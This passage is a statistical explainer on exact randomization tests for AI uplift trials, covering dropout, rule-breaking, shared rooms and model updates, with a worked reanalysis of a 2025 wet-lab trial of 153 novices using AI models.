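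This works best with a statistic based on ranks. If the analyst breaks ties at random, the reference distribution is the same for every set of scores, so the worst case is the set that makes the observed statistic smallest. Caughey and colleagues favour Stephenson ranks, where the analyst counts how many of all possible groups of *s* people have their top scorer in the AI arm. With *s* = 2, this count is almost the ordinary rank sum. A larger *s* gives more weight to the highest scores, which helps detect a few large gains. In simulations with 120 people, *s* = 10 worked well, but very large values made the test sensitive to outliers.

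With *s* = 3, the eight-person trial has 56 groups of three, and someone in the AI arm has the top score in 46 of them.

| Hypothesis | Ranks in the AI arm after filling in | Groups with an AI-arm top scorer | Assignments at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gained | 1, 6, 7, 8 | 46 | 5 of 70 | 0.071 |
| At most one person gained | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 36 | 19 of 70 | 0.271 |

In the first row, an assignment reaches 46 only if it puts the three highest ranks in the AI arm, which leaves five choices for the fourth person. In the second row, person H drops from rank 8 to rank 1 and everyone else moves up one rank. At the 10% level, the analyst can conclude that at least one person gained, but not that at least two did. Even if all four people in the AI arm had outscored everyone in the comparison arm, the same test could have shown only that at least two people gained.

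Repeating the test for other values of δ and other numbers of people gives a full set of limits that all hold at once, without a correction for multiple tests. This works because each p-value is the largest over every set of individual effects that fits its hypothesis, so the test can reject a true hypothesis only if it also rejects the true set of effects.

Caughey and colleagues applied the method to 20 shoe workers exposed to benzene and 20 similar people who were not. With 90% confidence, exposure would raise the share of cells with a certain kind of chromosome damage in at least 15 of the 40 people, and by more than 5 percentage points in at least nine. Nobody randomized the exposure, so these figures also depend on whether the matching made the groups comparable.

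In one simulation, 114 of 120 people gained 2 points and six lost 50, so the average effect was negative. The 90% lower limit for the number who gained averaged about 36, which is far below 114 but still shows that some people benefited, which can't be seen from the average effect alone.

### Making the limits less cautious

The worst case assumes that everyone with a large gain was assigned to the AI arm, which is unlikely under random assignment. As a result, the method can never show that more people gained than were in the AI arm. Caughey and colleagues simulated a trial of 120 people, 60 in each arm, in which everyone gained two standard deviations. The method gave usable limits for only the 50 largest gains.

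*Enhanced inference for distributions and quantiles of individual treatment effects* (Chen and Li, 2024) showed that these limits apply to the treated people alone. In an education experiment with 233 people, 164 of them treated, the original method had established with 90% confidence that at least 88 of the 233 (38%) gained. Chen and Li's result strengthens this to at least 88 of the 164 treated people (54%).

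Two methods extend the claim to all participants. The first also estimates how many people in the comparison arm would have gained, by running the test with the arms reversed, and adds the two counts. The second relies on the treated people being a random sample of all participants, so the chance that nearly all the large gains fell among them is small and can be calculated. In the education experiment, both methods raised the lower limit for the gain at the 75th percentile from 6.67 to 10 points.

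The better method depends on the distribution of the scores. When Chen and Li tripled the standard deviation of the treated scores while keeping their mean, the first method showed that at least 54 people gained and the second showed at least 70. The second method may therefore suit uplift trials in which access to the model widens the spread of scores.

Some of the uncertainty would remain in a trial of any size. In the earlier example, scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 without the model and 4, 6, 8 and 10 with it. Everyone may have gained 2 points, or a quarter of people may have gone from 2 to 10 while nobody else changed. The best possible lower limit for the share who gained is therefore one quarter.

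*Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, November 2026) showed how to reach such limits in large trials. It uses a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which counts only gaps in the AI arm's favour. As a completely randomized trial grows, the lower limits become at least as high as the best the two score distributions allow. The limits are also valid in small trials, but there they may be far from the best possible.

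### Passes that access caused

For pass-or-fail results, the analyst can count the passes in the AI arm that were due to access. Paul Rosenbaum called this an attributable effect:

*A* = Σ [*Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0)], summed over the AI arm.

If access made some people fail, each of them reduces *A* by one. To test whether *A* equals some number *a*, the analyst subtracts *a* from the AI arm's total passes and runs Fisher's exact test on the adjusted totals. The test uses only totals, so it doesn't matter whose passes the analyst removes.

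Suppose 50 of 100 people get the model and five of them pass, while nobody in the comparison arm passes. Let *A* be the number of passes that access caused. If *A* were 0, all five people would have passed anyway, and the probability that random assignment put them all in the AI arm is 0.028. If *A* were 1, four people would have passed anyway, and the probability that all four landed in the AI arm is 0.059. Only the first probability is below 0.05, so we can say with 95% confidence that access caused at least one of the five passes. The natural estimate of *A* is five, but this trial can't establish more than one at that confidence level.

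In *Randomization inference for treatment effects on a binary outcome* (2015), Rigdon and Hudgens turned this idea into an exact interval for the average effect. They found one range for the number of passes that access caused in the AI arm and another for the number it would have caused in the comparison arm, then combined the two with a Bonferroni correction. They also built a second interval by inverting the older exact test that Sudijono and colleagues compared with Fisher's. That older test tries every set of unseen outcomes that fits the data.

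Neither interval is ever wider than 100 percentage points, but this guarantee is weak because the data alone limit the average effect to a range of exactly that width. *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome* (Li and Ding, 2015) gives an example with 24 people, in which eight of 12 passed with treatment and five of 12 passed without it. Before any test, the net number of people helped could be anywhere from −9 to 15. The exact 95% interval runs from −3 to 13, which corresponds to anything from a 12.5-percentage-point drop in the pass rate to a 54-point rise.

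Computing the second interval used to take a number of tests that grew with the fourth power of the number of participants, *n*. Li and Ding reduced this to at most *n*² tests, and in the 24-person example from 2,160 tests to 421. When the arms are equal in size, an algorithm that Aronow, Chang and Lopatto published in 2025 needs on the order of *n* log *n* tests. Peng Zhang (2026) showed in *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* that 8 log₂ *n* tests are enough when participants are assigned by fair coin flips or within matched pairs, which is at most 53 tests for 100 people.

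Two facts make this possible. For each candidate average effect, the largest p-value comes from one of two sets of unseen outcomes, so the analyst can ignore the rest. That p-value never rises as the candidate moves away from the estimate, so the analyst can find each end of the interval by repeatedly halving the search range. Zhang also proved that no method based on inverting these tests can do fundamentally better than log *n*. The new algorithms save time without narrowing the intervals.

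### When a few large gains matter most

An average gain of 5 points could mean that everyone gained 5, or that one person in 20 gained 100 and the rest gained nothing. Both cases give the same result against a danger threshold based on average uplift, but the second could be much worse if a single capable person can cause a disaster. Du and Li make a similar point about vaccines, where the decision to use one may depend on severe reactions in a small share of people.

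The danger depends on a person's final score as well as the size of the gain. Someone who goes from 0 to 40 points may still be unable to carry out an attack, while someone who goes from 80 to 90 may become able to. The analyst should therefore also count how many people reach a dangerous level.

Randomized trials can show that some people gained, but they are much worse at showing that almost nobody did. If 10% of people pass without the model and 30% pass with it, the share who pass only because of the model could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, stress that a randomized trial can't determine this share. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how each person's result with the model is related to their result without it.

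Small numbers add to the problem. Suppose 50 of 100 participants get the model and none of them completes a dangerous task. The trial could still include four people who would have completed it with the model, if all four were assigned to the comparison arm. The probability of that assignment is 0.059, which is above 0.05, so a 95% upper limit can't exclude four such people. A developer could not use this result to claim that, even among these participants, the model would enable fewer than 4% to complete the task.

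Giving the model to more people helps answer this question. If 80 of the 100 had it and none succeeded, the upper limit would fall from four people to one. If all 100 had it, the trial would show exactly how many of them could complete the task with it. But without a comparison arm, there would be no way to tell whether the people who succeeded had needed the model.

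## Handling dropout, rule-breaking, shared rooms and model updates

The methods so far assume that all participants finish, follow the rules on using AI and don't affect one another, and that the model stays the same throughout. When one of these assumptions fails, a randomization test usually remains exact (dropout is the main exception), but for a broader hypothesis than the one the researchers meant to test.

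| Departure from the plan | Is the test still exact? | Sharp null it tests |
|---|---|---|
| People leave and the analyst deletes them | Only if assignment did not affect who left | Access changed nobody's score |
| People break the rules on using AI | Yes, if the analyst compares the assigned arms | Being assigned access changed nobody's score |
| Participants influence each other | Yes | Nobody's access changed anyone's score |
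| Each arm works in its own room | Yes, if researchers assigned individuals | The model, the room and the company changed nobody's score |
| The model changes during the trial | Yes | No version of the model changed anyone's score |

It is hard to tell how common these problems are, because Paskov and colleagues report the themes that their 16 interviewees raised but not how many people raised each one. They also rated how specific each of nine challenges is to language models. Only changes to the model during a study got the top rating. Interference between participants and uneven skill with AI got the middle rating, which is for problems that other trials also face but whose standard remedies are inadequate here.

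### When people leave

Suppose person H, who would have scored 30, leaves the eight-person trial before the end. Without H, the scores are 1, 6 and 9 in the AI arm and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the comparison arm. Of the 35 ways to choose three people out of seven, nine give a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is 9/35, or 0.257, up from 0.129 with the full data.

Those 35 assignments are the right ones only if the same seven people would have stayed whichever arm they were assigned to. If H left because the model was frustrating, H would have stayed if assigned to the comparison arm, and the 35 assignments leave out results the trial could have produced.

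The test can still be exact after dropouts are deleted, even if dropping out depends on how well people do. Suppose that anyone who struggles quits, whichever arm they are in. Under the sharp null, the same people would struggle and quit under every assignment. Heng, Zhang and Feng (2023), in *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes*, give the general condition that assignment may affect who is missing only through its effect on the results. The observed data alone cannot refute this condition. It is more plausible when participants don't know their arm, but in an uplift trial they will almost certainly notice whether they have a chatbot.

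As a larger example, suppose access has no effect on performance, and 20 of 100 people in each arm would pass. Half of the 80 people who would fail in the AI arm leave, while everyone in the comparison arm stays. Deleting the dropouts leaves pass rates of 20 of 60 and 20 of 100, and Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value just under 0.05. A trial like this would wrongly find uplift about half the time. Equal dropout in the two arms would not rule out this problem, because different kinds of people may leave each arm.

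Researchers can avoid some of this by finishing consent, screening and training before they tell participants which arm they are in. Analysts can safely exclude anyone who leaves before that point.

### Bounding the damage

If people leave later, the analyst can try every score they might have had and keep the largest p-value. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) shows that this kind of bound controls the false-positive rate without assuming anything about why data are missing. For a difference in means, the worst case is that everyone missing from the AI arm had the lowest possible score and everyone missing from the comparison arm had the highest.

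If we give H a score of 0, 32 of the 70 assignments give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.457. The p-value falls as H's assumed score rises, and stays at 9/70, or 0.129, for scores of 9 and above. The full-data p-value therefore lies between 0.129 and 0.457, whatever H would have scored.

A missing comparison participant is harder to handle if scores have no maximum. Suppose person D leaves instead of H. If D's score could have been arbitrarily high, the worst-case p-value for the difference in means is 40/70, or 0.571. Using a rank sum lowers it to 31/70, or 0.443, because even an arbitrarily high score only gets the top rank.

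The worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful, so it helps to also report the tipping point, which is the number of passes among the leavers at which the result stops being significant. Suppose 15 of 50 people in the AI arm pass, against 5 of 50 in the comparison arm, and five people in each arm left early without passing. Counting all ten leavers as failures gives a p-value of 0.011. In the worst case, where only the five comparison leavers count as passes, it rises to 0.178. The p-value stays below 0.05 if at most two of those five count as passes. Only 5 of the 45 people who stayed in the comparison arm passed, so three or more passes among its five leavers would be surprising.

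Counting everyone who drops out as a failure also gives an exact test if the researchers chose "completed the task within the trial" as the outcome beforehand, because no results are missing. But the hypothesis then covers persistence as well as skill, so a rejection might mean only that the model kept people from giving up.

Heng and colleagues' method recovers some power when their condition holds. The analyst predicts the missing scores from information such as earlier test results, using any model, then repeats the prediction from scratch after every redraw of the assignment. The test stays exact even if the predictions are poor. It does not protect against dropout caused by people knowing their arm, so in an uplift trial it can supplement the bounds but not replace them.

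Some people complete only part of a trial with several tasks. *Two-sample Testing with Block-wise Missingness in Multi-source Data* (2025) proves that an ordinary shuffle can fail when the arms differ in which results are missing. It proposes shuffling only among people with the same pattern of missing results, such as those who finished the first two tasks and skipped the third. This works if missingness depends on the scores in the same way in both arms, apart from a constant factor. It would not have helped in the example with 100 people per arm, because the only people who dropped out were participants in the AI arm who were failing.

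### When people break the rules

Someone in the comparison arm may secretly use a chatbot at home, and someone in the AI arm may never open the model. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where people not given the drug usually can't get it. Paying people for good results makes the trial more realistic but also gives the comparison arm a reason to cheat.

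The analyst should keep everyone in their assigned arm, whatever they did afterwards. The test then remains exact, because rule-breaking doesn't alter the random draw. It tests whether being assigned access changed anyone's result, but it loses power because the arms differ less in their actual use of AI. Suppose 80% of the AI arm and 30% of the comparison arm use a model. If everyone who uses AI gains equally, the difference between the arms is only half of that gain, and the trial needs about four times as many people to have the same power as one in which everyone follows the rules. Rule-breaking like this is dangerous in a safety trial because it hides uplift.

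Some of the experts proposed monitoring the comparison arm and removing anyone who breaks the rules, or offering an amnesty after the study so that researchers can exclude data from people who confess. Removal creates the same problem as dropout, because the people who cheat may be the most determined, and their counterparts stay in the AI arm. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in each arm would pass with or without AI, and nobody else would. If researchers remove ten of the comparison arm's passers for cheating, the pass rate is 20% in the AI arm and 11% in the comparison arm. An amnesty is still useful because it shows how many people in the comparison arm used AI, and therefore how diluted the comparison is. Preventing cheating is better, and the experts' suggestions included lending participants restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network.

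### Asking about the people who would use the model

A developer may care more about the model's effect on people who use it than about the effect of offering access. Forastiere and colleagues study the effect on users in trials where nobody in the comparison arm can get the treatment. They divide participants into compliers, who would use the model if given access, and never-takers, who wouldn't. The analyst can identify each group from usage logs in the AI arm, but can't in the comparison arm.

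They also assume that assignment has no effect on never-takers. The average effect on compliers is then the average effect of assignment divided by the share of compliers. If one of the four people in the AI arm of the eight-person trial never opened the model, the estimate is 8/0.75, or about 10.7 items. Under the same assumption, if assignment has no effect on compliers, it has no effect on anyone, so the ordinary test is already an exact test of no effect on compliers, and the reason to use a more complicated test is to gain power.

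Donald Rubin proposed this method in 1998. It works like the posterior predictive check for a constant effect, except that the unknown is each comparison participant's compliance type instead of the size of the effect. The analyst fits a Bayesian model of who complies and how each type scores, uses it to draw the missing types, and then keeps everyone's type and score fixed in each redraw of the assignment.

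Suppose person E, who scored 1, is the one who never opened the model. Simply deleting E would leave 6, 9 and 30 against 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a p-value of 1/35, or 0.029. That is too small, because any never-takers in the comparison arm are still there. If exactly one of those four people is a never-taker, there are four possibilities:

| Assumed never-taker | Difference between compliers | Assignments at least as extreme | p-value |
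|---|---|---|---|
| A, who scored 2 | 11.0 | 6 of 70 | 0.086 |
| B, who scored 3 | 11.3 | 6 of 70 | 0.086 |
| C, who scored 4 | 11.7 | 5 of 70 | 0.071 |
| D, who scored 5 | 12.0 | 5 of 70 | 0.071 |

If all four are equally likely, the average p-value is 0.079. This is lower than the 0.129 from the test by assignment, but it depends on guesses about people's types that cannot be checked with the trial's data.

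Forastiere and colleagues tested how much such guesses matter by simulating trials of 500 people, 30% of them compliers. They compared two statistics. One was the ratio used above, the difference between the arms divided by the share of compliers, which hardly depends on who is drawn as a complier. It kept the false-positive rate near 5%. The other was the difference between compliers alone, as in the table, and its performance depended heavily on how the analyst drew the types:

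- Drawing them on the assumption that the model has no effect gave a false-positive rate of about 1%, but power fell to zero in some cases where compliers and never-takers would have scored similarly without treatment.
- Drawing them without that assumption gave about 30% more power than the ratio on average, but in some cases rejected a true null too often.

Using information that predicts who will comply reduced both problems. But when the researchers deliberately fitted a wrong model, the second approach's false-positive rate reached 60%. The rate for a purely Bayesian test, without the redraws, approached 100%. The researchers recommend using the ratio if the model is doubtful.

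The complier analysis assumes that assignment affects outcomes only through use of the model, which will usually be doubtful in an uplift trial. People who ignore the model may still be affected by their assignment, for instance if being denied AI would have discouraged them. Use is also a matter of degree. METR reports that 40% of participants in the 153-novice trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped the models troubleshoot experiments. The test by assignment should therefore be the main result and the complier analysis a secondary one.

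### Shared benches and separate rooms

If participants can influence each other, two potential outcomes per person are not enough, because person *i*'s score may depend on the whole list of assignments, **z**. We write that score as *Y*ᵢ(**z**). As in the trial of developers' tasks, the usual test is still exact for the broader sharp null, under which *Y*ᵢ(**z**) is the same for every **z** that the trial could have drawn.

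Rejecting Fisher's null hypothesis means that somebody's access changed somebody's score, though perhaps not their own. If people with the model finish preparing sooner and occupy the only microscope, the comparison arm does worse and the AI arm appears to benefit. If everyone with a model instead passes its advice to a neighbour, both arms may improve by the same amount, and the difference between them disappears. Recruiting more people who share in this way would not restore the difference.

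The ordinary test isn't exact for the narrower hypothesis that one's own access has no effect but a neighbour's might, because that hypothesis doesn't determine the unseen scores. But the analyst can test for spillover directly. Suppose people work in pairs at benches, and researchers flip a coin to decide whether each person gets AI. Before seeing any results, the analyst picks one person at each bench. Six of the people picked are in the comparison arm, and three of those six have a partner with AI. If a partner's access makes no difference to them, all 20 ways of choosing which three have such partners are equally likely. If those three have the highest scores of the six, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

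Many researchers prefer to prevent spillover by giving each arm its own room. If they assign individuals at random and then send each arm to its room, shuffling individuals is still valid, unlike in a trial that randomizes rooms of people who were already grouped together. But researchers can't tell from a small p-value whether the difference came from the model, the room or the other participants, because one gifted participant might help everyone in the room, with or without AI.

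Paskov and colleagues list staggered scheduling as another way to keep the arms apart. It lets both arms use the same room at different times, but it confounds model access with the time of day or the week. Using several rooms or sessions for each arm is better, because the analyst can then see how much results vary between rooms or sessions with the same model access. Having the arms swap rooms halfway through also helps, although a room's effect may be larger early in the trial than late.

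Access can also affect results through participants' expectations, since people who know they have a powerful model may try harder or give up less easily. Researchers can at least keep graders from knowing who had the model. Whether to count the effect of participants' expectations as uplift depends on the question, but it seems reasonable to include it when predicting real misuse.

### Models that change and users who learn

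An interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing many more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Under the sharp null that no version of the model changes anyone's result, each person's score would be the same whichever version they had. An update therefore doesn't invalidate the test, though it does affect what the estimate means.

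Suppose 15 of the first 50 people with the model pass, compared with 5 of 50 without it. An update then makes the model refuse every useful request, and among the next 100 participants, 5 of 50 pass in each arm. Over the whole trial, 20% pass with the model and 10% without it, giving a one-sided p-value of about 0.04. This 10-point uplift is an average of 20 points before the update and none after it. If the researchers recorded when the update happened, the analyst can test each period separately, redrawing assignments within that period. The first period alone gives a p-value of 0.011, which is below 0.025, the Bonferroni threshold for two tests.

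Comparing the periods before and after an update is less reliable, because nobody randomly assigned people to take part early or late. To compare versions properly, researchers need to randomly assign the versions to people taking part at the same time. An update that reaches some people before others is harder to handle unless researchers log which version each person had.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole trial, which requires the developer to be willing to keep that version available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state which version they tested, whether it matched the released one and which safeguards were active. If the versions differ, it also asks developers to estimate how much their capabilities differ.

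Using one model version throughout a trial makes the result easier to interpret but may make it out of date. METR counted four launches of new frontier models during the 153-novice trial. Researchers can instead define the treatment as "the best model available that week", which is closer to what real users have. The test is exact for that treatment too, but nobody can repeat the trial later with the same models.

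Participants also get better at using AI with practice. If one arm happens by chance to have more skill with AI, the randomization test is still valid, because the redraws include assignments with the same kinds of imbalance. Paskov and colleagues' warning that uneven skill may confound a trial therefore doesn't apply to the test in that case. Uneven skill does reduce power, and several of the experts' suggestions address this, such as stratifying by earlier experience or adjusting for it afterwards. Training everyone beforehand also reduces the variation, but the trial then measures uplift for trained users.

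If participants repeat similar tasks, the analyst can test whether the effect of access grows as they learn. The outcome is each person's last score minus their first. The null hypothesis is that access adds the same amount to a person's first and last scores, though this amount may differ from one person to another. The amount then cancels out, so each person's difference would be the same with or without access, and the usual test is exact. Suppose the scores of four people with AI rise by 1, 4, 5 and 7 items, and those of four people without it rise by 0, 1, 2 and 3. Five of the 70 possible assignments give a gap at least this large, so the p-value is 0.071.

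## A full worked example: the 2025 wet-lab trial of 153 novices

The trial of 153 novices is a good test of the whole method because its results are public and its main outcome is simple. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. METR puts the cost at $1.9 million.

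The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet only. Everyone worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The primary outcome was whether a person completed all three "core" tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

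| Outcome | AI arm (77 people) | Internet arm (76 people) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.290 |

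### Nine completions

The p-values come from Fisher's exact test. For the primary outcome, they depend on how a random draw of 77 people out of 153 would divide the nine who completed the core tasks. With at least four of the nine in the AI arm, the trial could have produced these p-values:

| Completions in the AI arm, out of nine | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 4 (the actual result) | 0.759 |
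| 5 | 0.508 |
| 6 | 0.254 |
| 7 | 0.086 |
| 8 | 0.018 |
| 9 | 0.002 |

The published p-value of 0.759 is correct. With nine completions in total, the result could have been significant only if at least eight were in the AI arm. Even a seven-to-two split, which would look like a large advantage for AI, gives a p-value of 0.086.

Given the internet arm's actual five completions, the AI arm would have needed 13 completions, or 17% of its members, for a p-value of 0.041. Twelve would have given 0.064.

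### What the trial could detect and what it rules out

The researchers planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. At those rates, a one-sided z-test (a large-sample comparison of two proportions) with 75 people per arm would have had 90% power.

The plan assumed that 53% of the internet arm would succeed at cell culture, which was close to the actual 55%. The other two core tasks caused the shortfall. The plan assumed success rates in the internet arm of 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%.

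Outside experts were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median forecast for the internet arm was 12%. The trial paper gives a forecast of 27% for the AI arm.

The researchers calculate that, at the internet arm's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion and 73% power to detect a tripling. Those figures seem too high for the test they used, Fisher's exact test, which is conservative when successes are rare. A direct calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%, so the trial would have missed a doubling about three times out of four.

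But data with low power to detect an effect can still be informative about large ones. Here, they put an upper limit on how many of the 153 people would have completed the core tasks if everyone had had the models. The AI arm is a random sample of the 153, and four of its members completed them. If 15 of the 153 would have succeeded with the models, a random draw would put four or fewer of them in the AI arm only 4.7% of the time. If 14 would have, the probability is 7.6%. So, with 95% confidence, at most 14 would have succeeded.

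Five people succeeded without the models, so at least five of the 153 would have succeeded if nobody had used them. The average uplift for these participants was therefore at most (14 − 5)/153, or 5.9 percentage points. This one-sided limit requires no assumption about individual effects, but it treats the assignment as a single draw from all 153 people. The researchers' two-sided 95% interval runs from −9.9 to 6.9 points.

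Both limits exclude the 21.6-point gain that the trial was designed to detect and the 15-point gain that METR mentions as an example of the larger uplift a future trial might find. The result is less reassuring on a ratio scale. The AI arm's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet arm's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could still have more than doubled a low success rate.

### Coin flips or fixed splits

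The reported p-values are based on treating all 153 people as one group, but the researchers assigned them separately in two strata, a morning session and an afternoon session. The trial paper calls the method "stratified simple randomization", which normally means an independent coin flip for each person within each session.

The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the researchers used fixed splits rather than coin flips. Coin flips would produce arms of 76 and 77 only about 13% of the time. Splitting each session as evenly as possible would always produce them, because with 153 people one session has an odd number and the other an even number. The researchers also say they stratified to make sure that each session had enough workstations, which coin flips would not guarantee.

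If the researchers assigned each participant by a fair coin flip, the pooled test is exact given the observed arm sizes. If they fixed the split within each session, the analyst should redraw assignments within sessions.

Permuting within sessions makes little difference in this trial. With two sessions of about equal size, the p-value for the primary outcome would be between about 0.75 and 0.77, regardless of how the nine completions were split between morning and afternoon. For cell culture, a test within sessions could lower the p-value from 0.059 to below 0.05, but only if the morning and afternoon success rates differed by roughly 30 percentage points.

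The researchers published their assignment program, which takes its random seed, at preregistered times, from a public source of random numbers run by the US standards institute NIST. An analyst with the data could reproduce the assignment procedure by running the same program with thousands of other seeds, without having to guess how it worked.

### The cell-culture result

Cell culture is the most suggestive of the individual results, and it shows that small analysis choices can decide whether a result near the threshold is significant. The researchers originally registered a z-test but switched to Fisher's exact test when successes turned out to be rare, before they learned who was in which arm. The switch makes no practical difference for the primary outcome, where the z-test gives p = 0.64. For cell culture, the z-test gives p = 0.042, so the original plan would have produced a significant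 result.

The switch was still reasonable. The blinded researchers could not have known which way it would move the result, and Fisher's test is exact for the sharp null. With 95 successes in total, the next possible p-value below 0.059 is about 0.03, so Fisher's test at the 5% level would wrongly reject the sharp null only about 3% of the time. P-values of 0.042 and 0.059 are about the same amount of evidence here.

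Both figures are for the hypothesis that access changed nobody's cell-culture result. The same p-value would also be valid for the hypothesis that average uplift was zero or negative if the arms were equal in size, but they had 77 and 76 people. Sudijono and colleagues recommend doubling the p-value when arms are unequal, which gives 0.118. That is probably far too cautious here, because the arms differ by only one person.

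The method of assignment matters more for this hypothesis. The doubling rule requires an exchangeable assignment, one whose probability stays the same if any two people are swapped. Fixed splits within sessions aren't exchangeable, because swapping a morning participant with an afternoon one can change how many people each session has in each arm. With fixed splits, though, the session with an even number of people would be exactly balanced, and Fisher's test on that session alone would need no doubling.

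If the researchers assigned participants by flipping fair coins, the points statistic that Sudijono and colleagues use for that design is a better option than doubling. For cell culture, the AI arm's 53 successes and the internet arm's 34 failures each count as +1, and the other 66 results each count as −1, for a total of 21. The p-value is 0.053, which is valid for the average effect without doubling.

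None of these figures is adjusted for the number of tests. The researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without a correction because they considered each task a separate skill. Omitting the correction is defensible for someone who wants to know about cell culture in particular, but anyone who picks out cell culture because it had the smallest p-value should use the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. None of the results comes close to meeting that threshold.

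### Why the smaller p-value counts for less

The trial paper also reports a significant result for cell culture, with a p-value of 0.025. It comes from a "per-protocol" analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or completed all five tasks. In this group, 51 of the 64 people in the AI arm succeeded (79.7%), compared with 40 of the 64 in the internet arm (62.5%).

The random assignment may have affected attendance, so a small p-value could reflect a difference in who stayed, as it could whenever dropouts are excluded. Including people because they completed all five tasks is more of a problem, because it depends on the results that the trial was measuring. A blinded committee decided who qualified, which prevents favouritism but not this kind of selection.

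The equal arms of 64 may look like the balanced design that needs no doubling, but attendance produced them, not the random draw.

There is no obvious sign that leaving out these 25 people biased the comparison. Two of the 13 from the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture, as had two of the 12 from the internet arm. Removing them leaves the AI arm still 11 successes ahead, but in smaller groups with fewer failures, so the p-value falls. If only three more of the AI arm's unsuccessful participants had met the attendance rule, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

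The full analysis includes all 153 people and counts any unfinished task as a failure, so the test remains exact. The researchers call the 25 "non-completers" but still include the four cell-culture successes in their totals.

Dropout almost certainly isn't hiding a significant result. None of the 25 people who left early had completed the core tasks. If they had all stayed, at least nine of the 13 in the AI arm would have had to complete the tasks for the primary result to become significant, even if none of the 12 in the internet arm did. Only four of the 64 who stayed in the AI arm completed them.

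### Separate rooms and new models

The two arms worked in separate spaces, so better equipment in one room or one unusually helpful participant could have contributed to the difference in cell culture. Comparing the morning and afternoon groups within each arm would help detect the influence of particular people, but it would not detect a fault in a room that both groups used.

Illicit use of AI seems to have been rare. The researchers blocked AI sites for the internet arm, and in an exit survey 65 of its 76 members said they had never used an AI tool during the study. Four admitted to some use and seven gave no answer. The main analysis rightly included the four, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

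The models available to the AI arm changed during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 in session 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 in session 35, so they had Opus 4.1 for only the last five sessions. The trial therefore tested access to the leading models as they came out, and it can't separate the effect of GPT-5 from that of the earlier models.

The researchers also lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, because the original mark was too high for the materials they had supplied. They again chose the new mark before they knew who was in which arm, setting it to match their own staff's results, so the randomization test is still exact.

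### Steps reached and time taken

Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers also split the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22, the exception being the last step of cloning. (The summary in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16.)

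The steps are far from independent, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, and because the same people did all the tasks, as in OpenAI's trial. Treating the steps as independent coin flips would wrongly give a probability of about one in 180,000 for a lead on at least 21 of 22.

The researchers fitted a separate ordinal regression for each task to estimate how access shifts the odds of getting beyond each step. The probability that access helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. The regression assumes that access multiplies those odds by the same factor at every step, which is doubtful if the AI models were better at helping people start than at helping them finish.

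A randomization test could use the same data without that assumption. For each task, the analyst would rank people by the furthest step they reached, add up the ranks in the AI arm, and divide that sum's difference from its expected value by its standard deviation across redraws of the random assignment. The test statistic would be the total of these results over the four tasks. Each redraw would reassign people to arms within their sessions, keeping each person's results on all four tasks together.

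The published figures allow a rough version for cell culture. Besides the final pass mark, the researchers set an easier "milestone", which 58 people in the AI arm and 49 in the internet arm reached. That gives three levels:

| Furthest level in cell culture | AI arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Below the milestone | 19 | 27 |
| Milestone only | 5 | 7 |
| Success | 53 | 42 |

A rank-sum test of these levels gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.050, compared with 0.059 for success alone. The gain is small because only 12 people are in the middle level. Using all the recorded steps would help more on the harder tasks, where few people succeeded but many made some progress.

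The arms differ more clearly in time to success. People in the AI arm took an average of 33.3 days to succeed at cell culture and those in the internet arm took 39.3, with failures counted as taking the full limit of about 53 days. The difference is 6 days, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 11.1 and a p-value of 0.02. The interval and p-value come from a large-sample method, which assumes that people who left early would have progressed like those who stayed.

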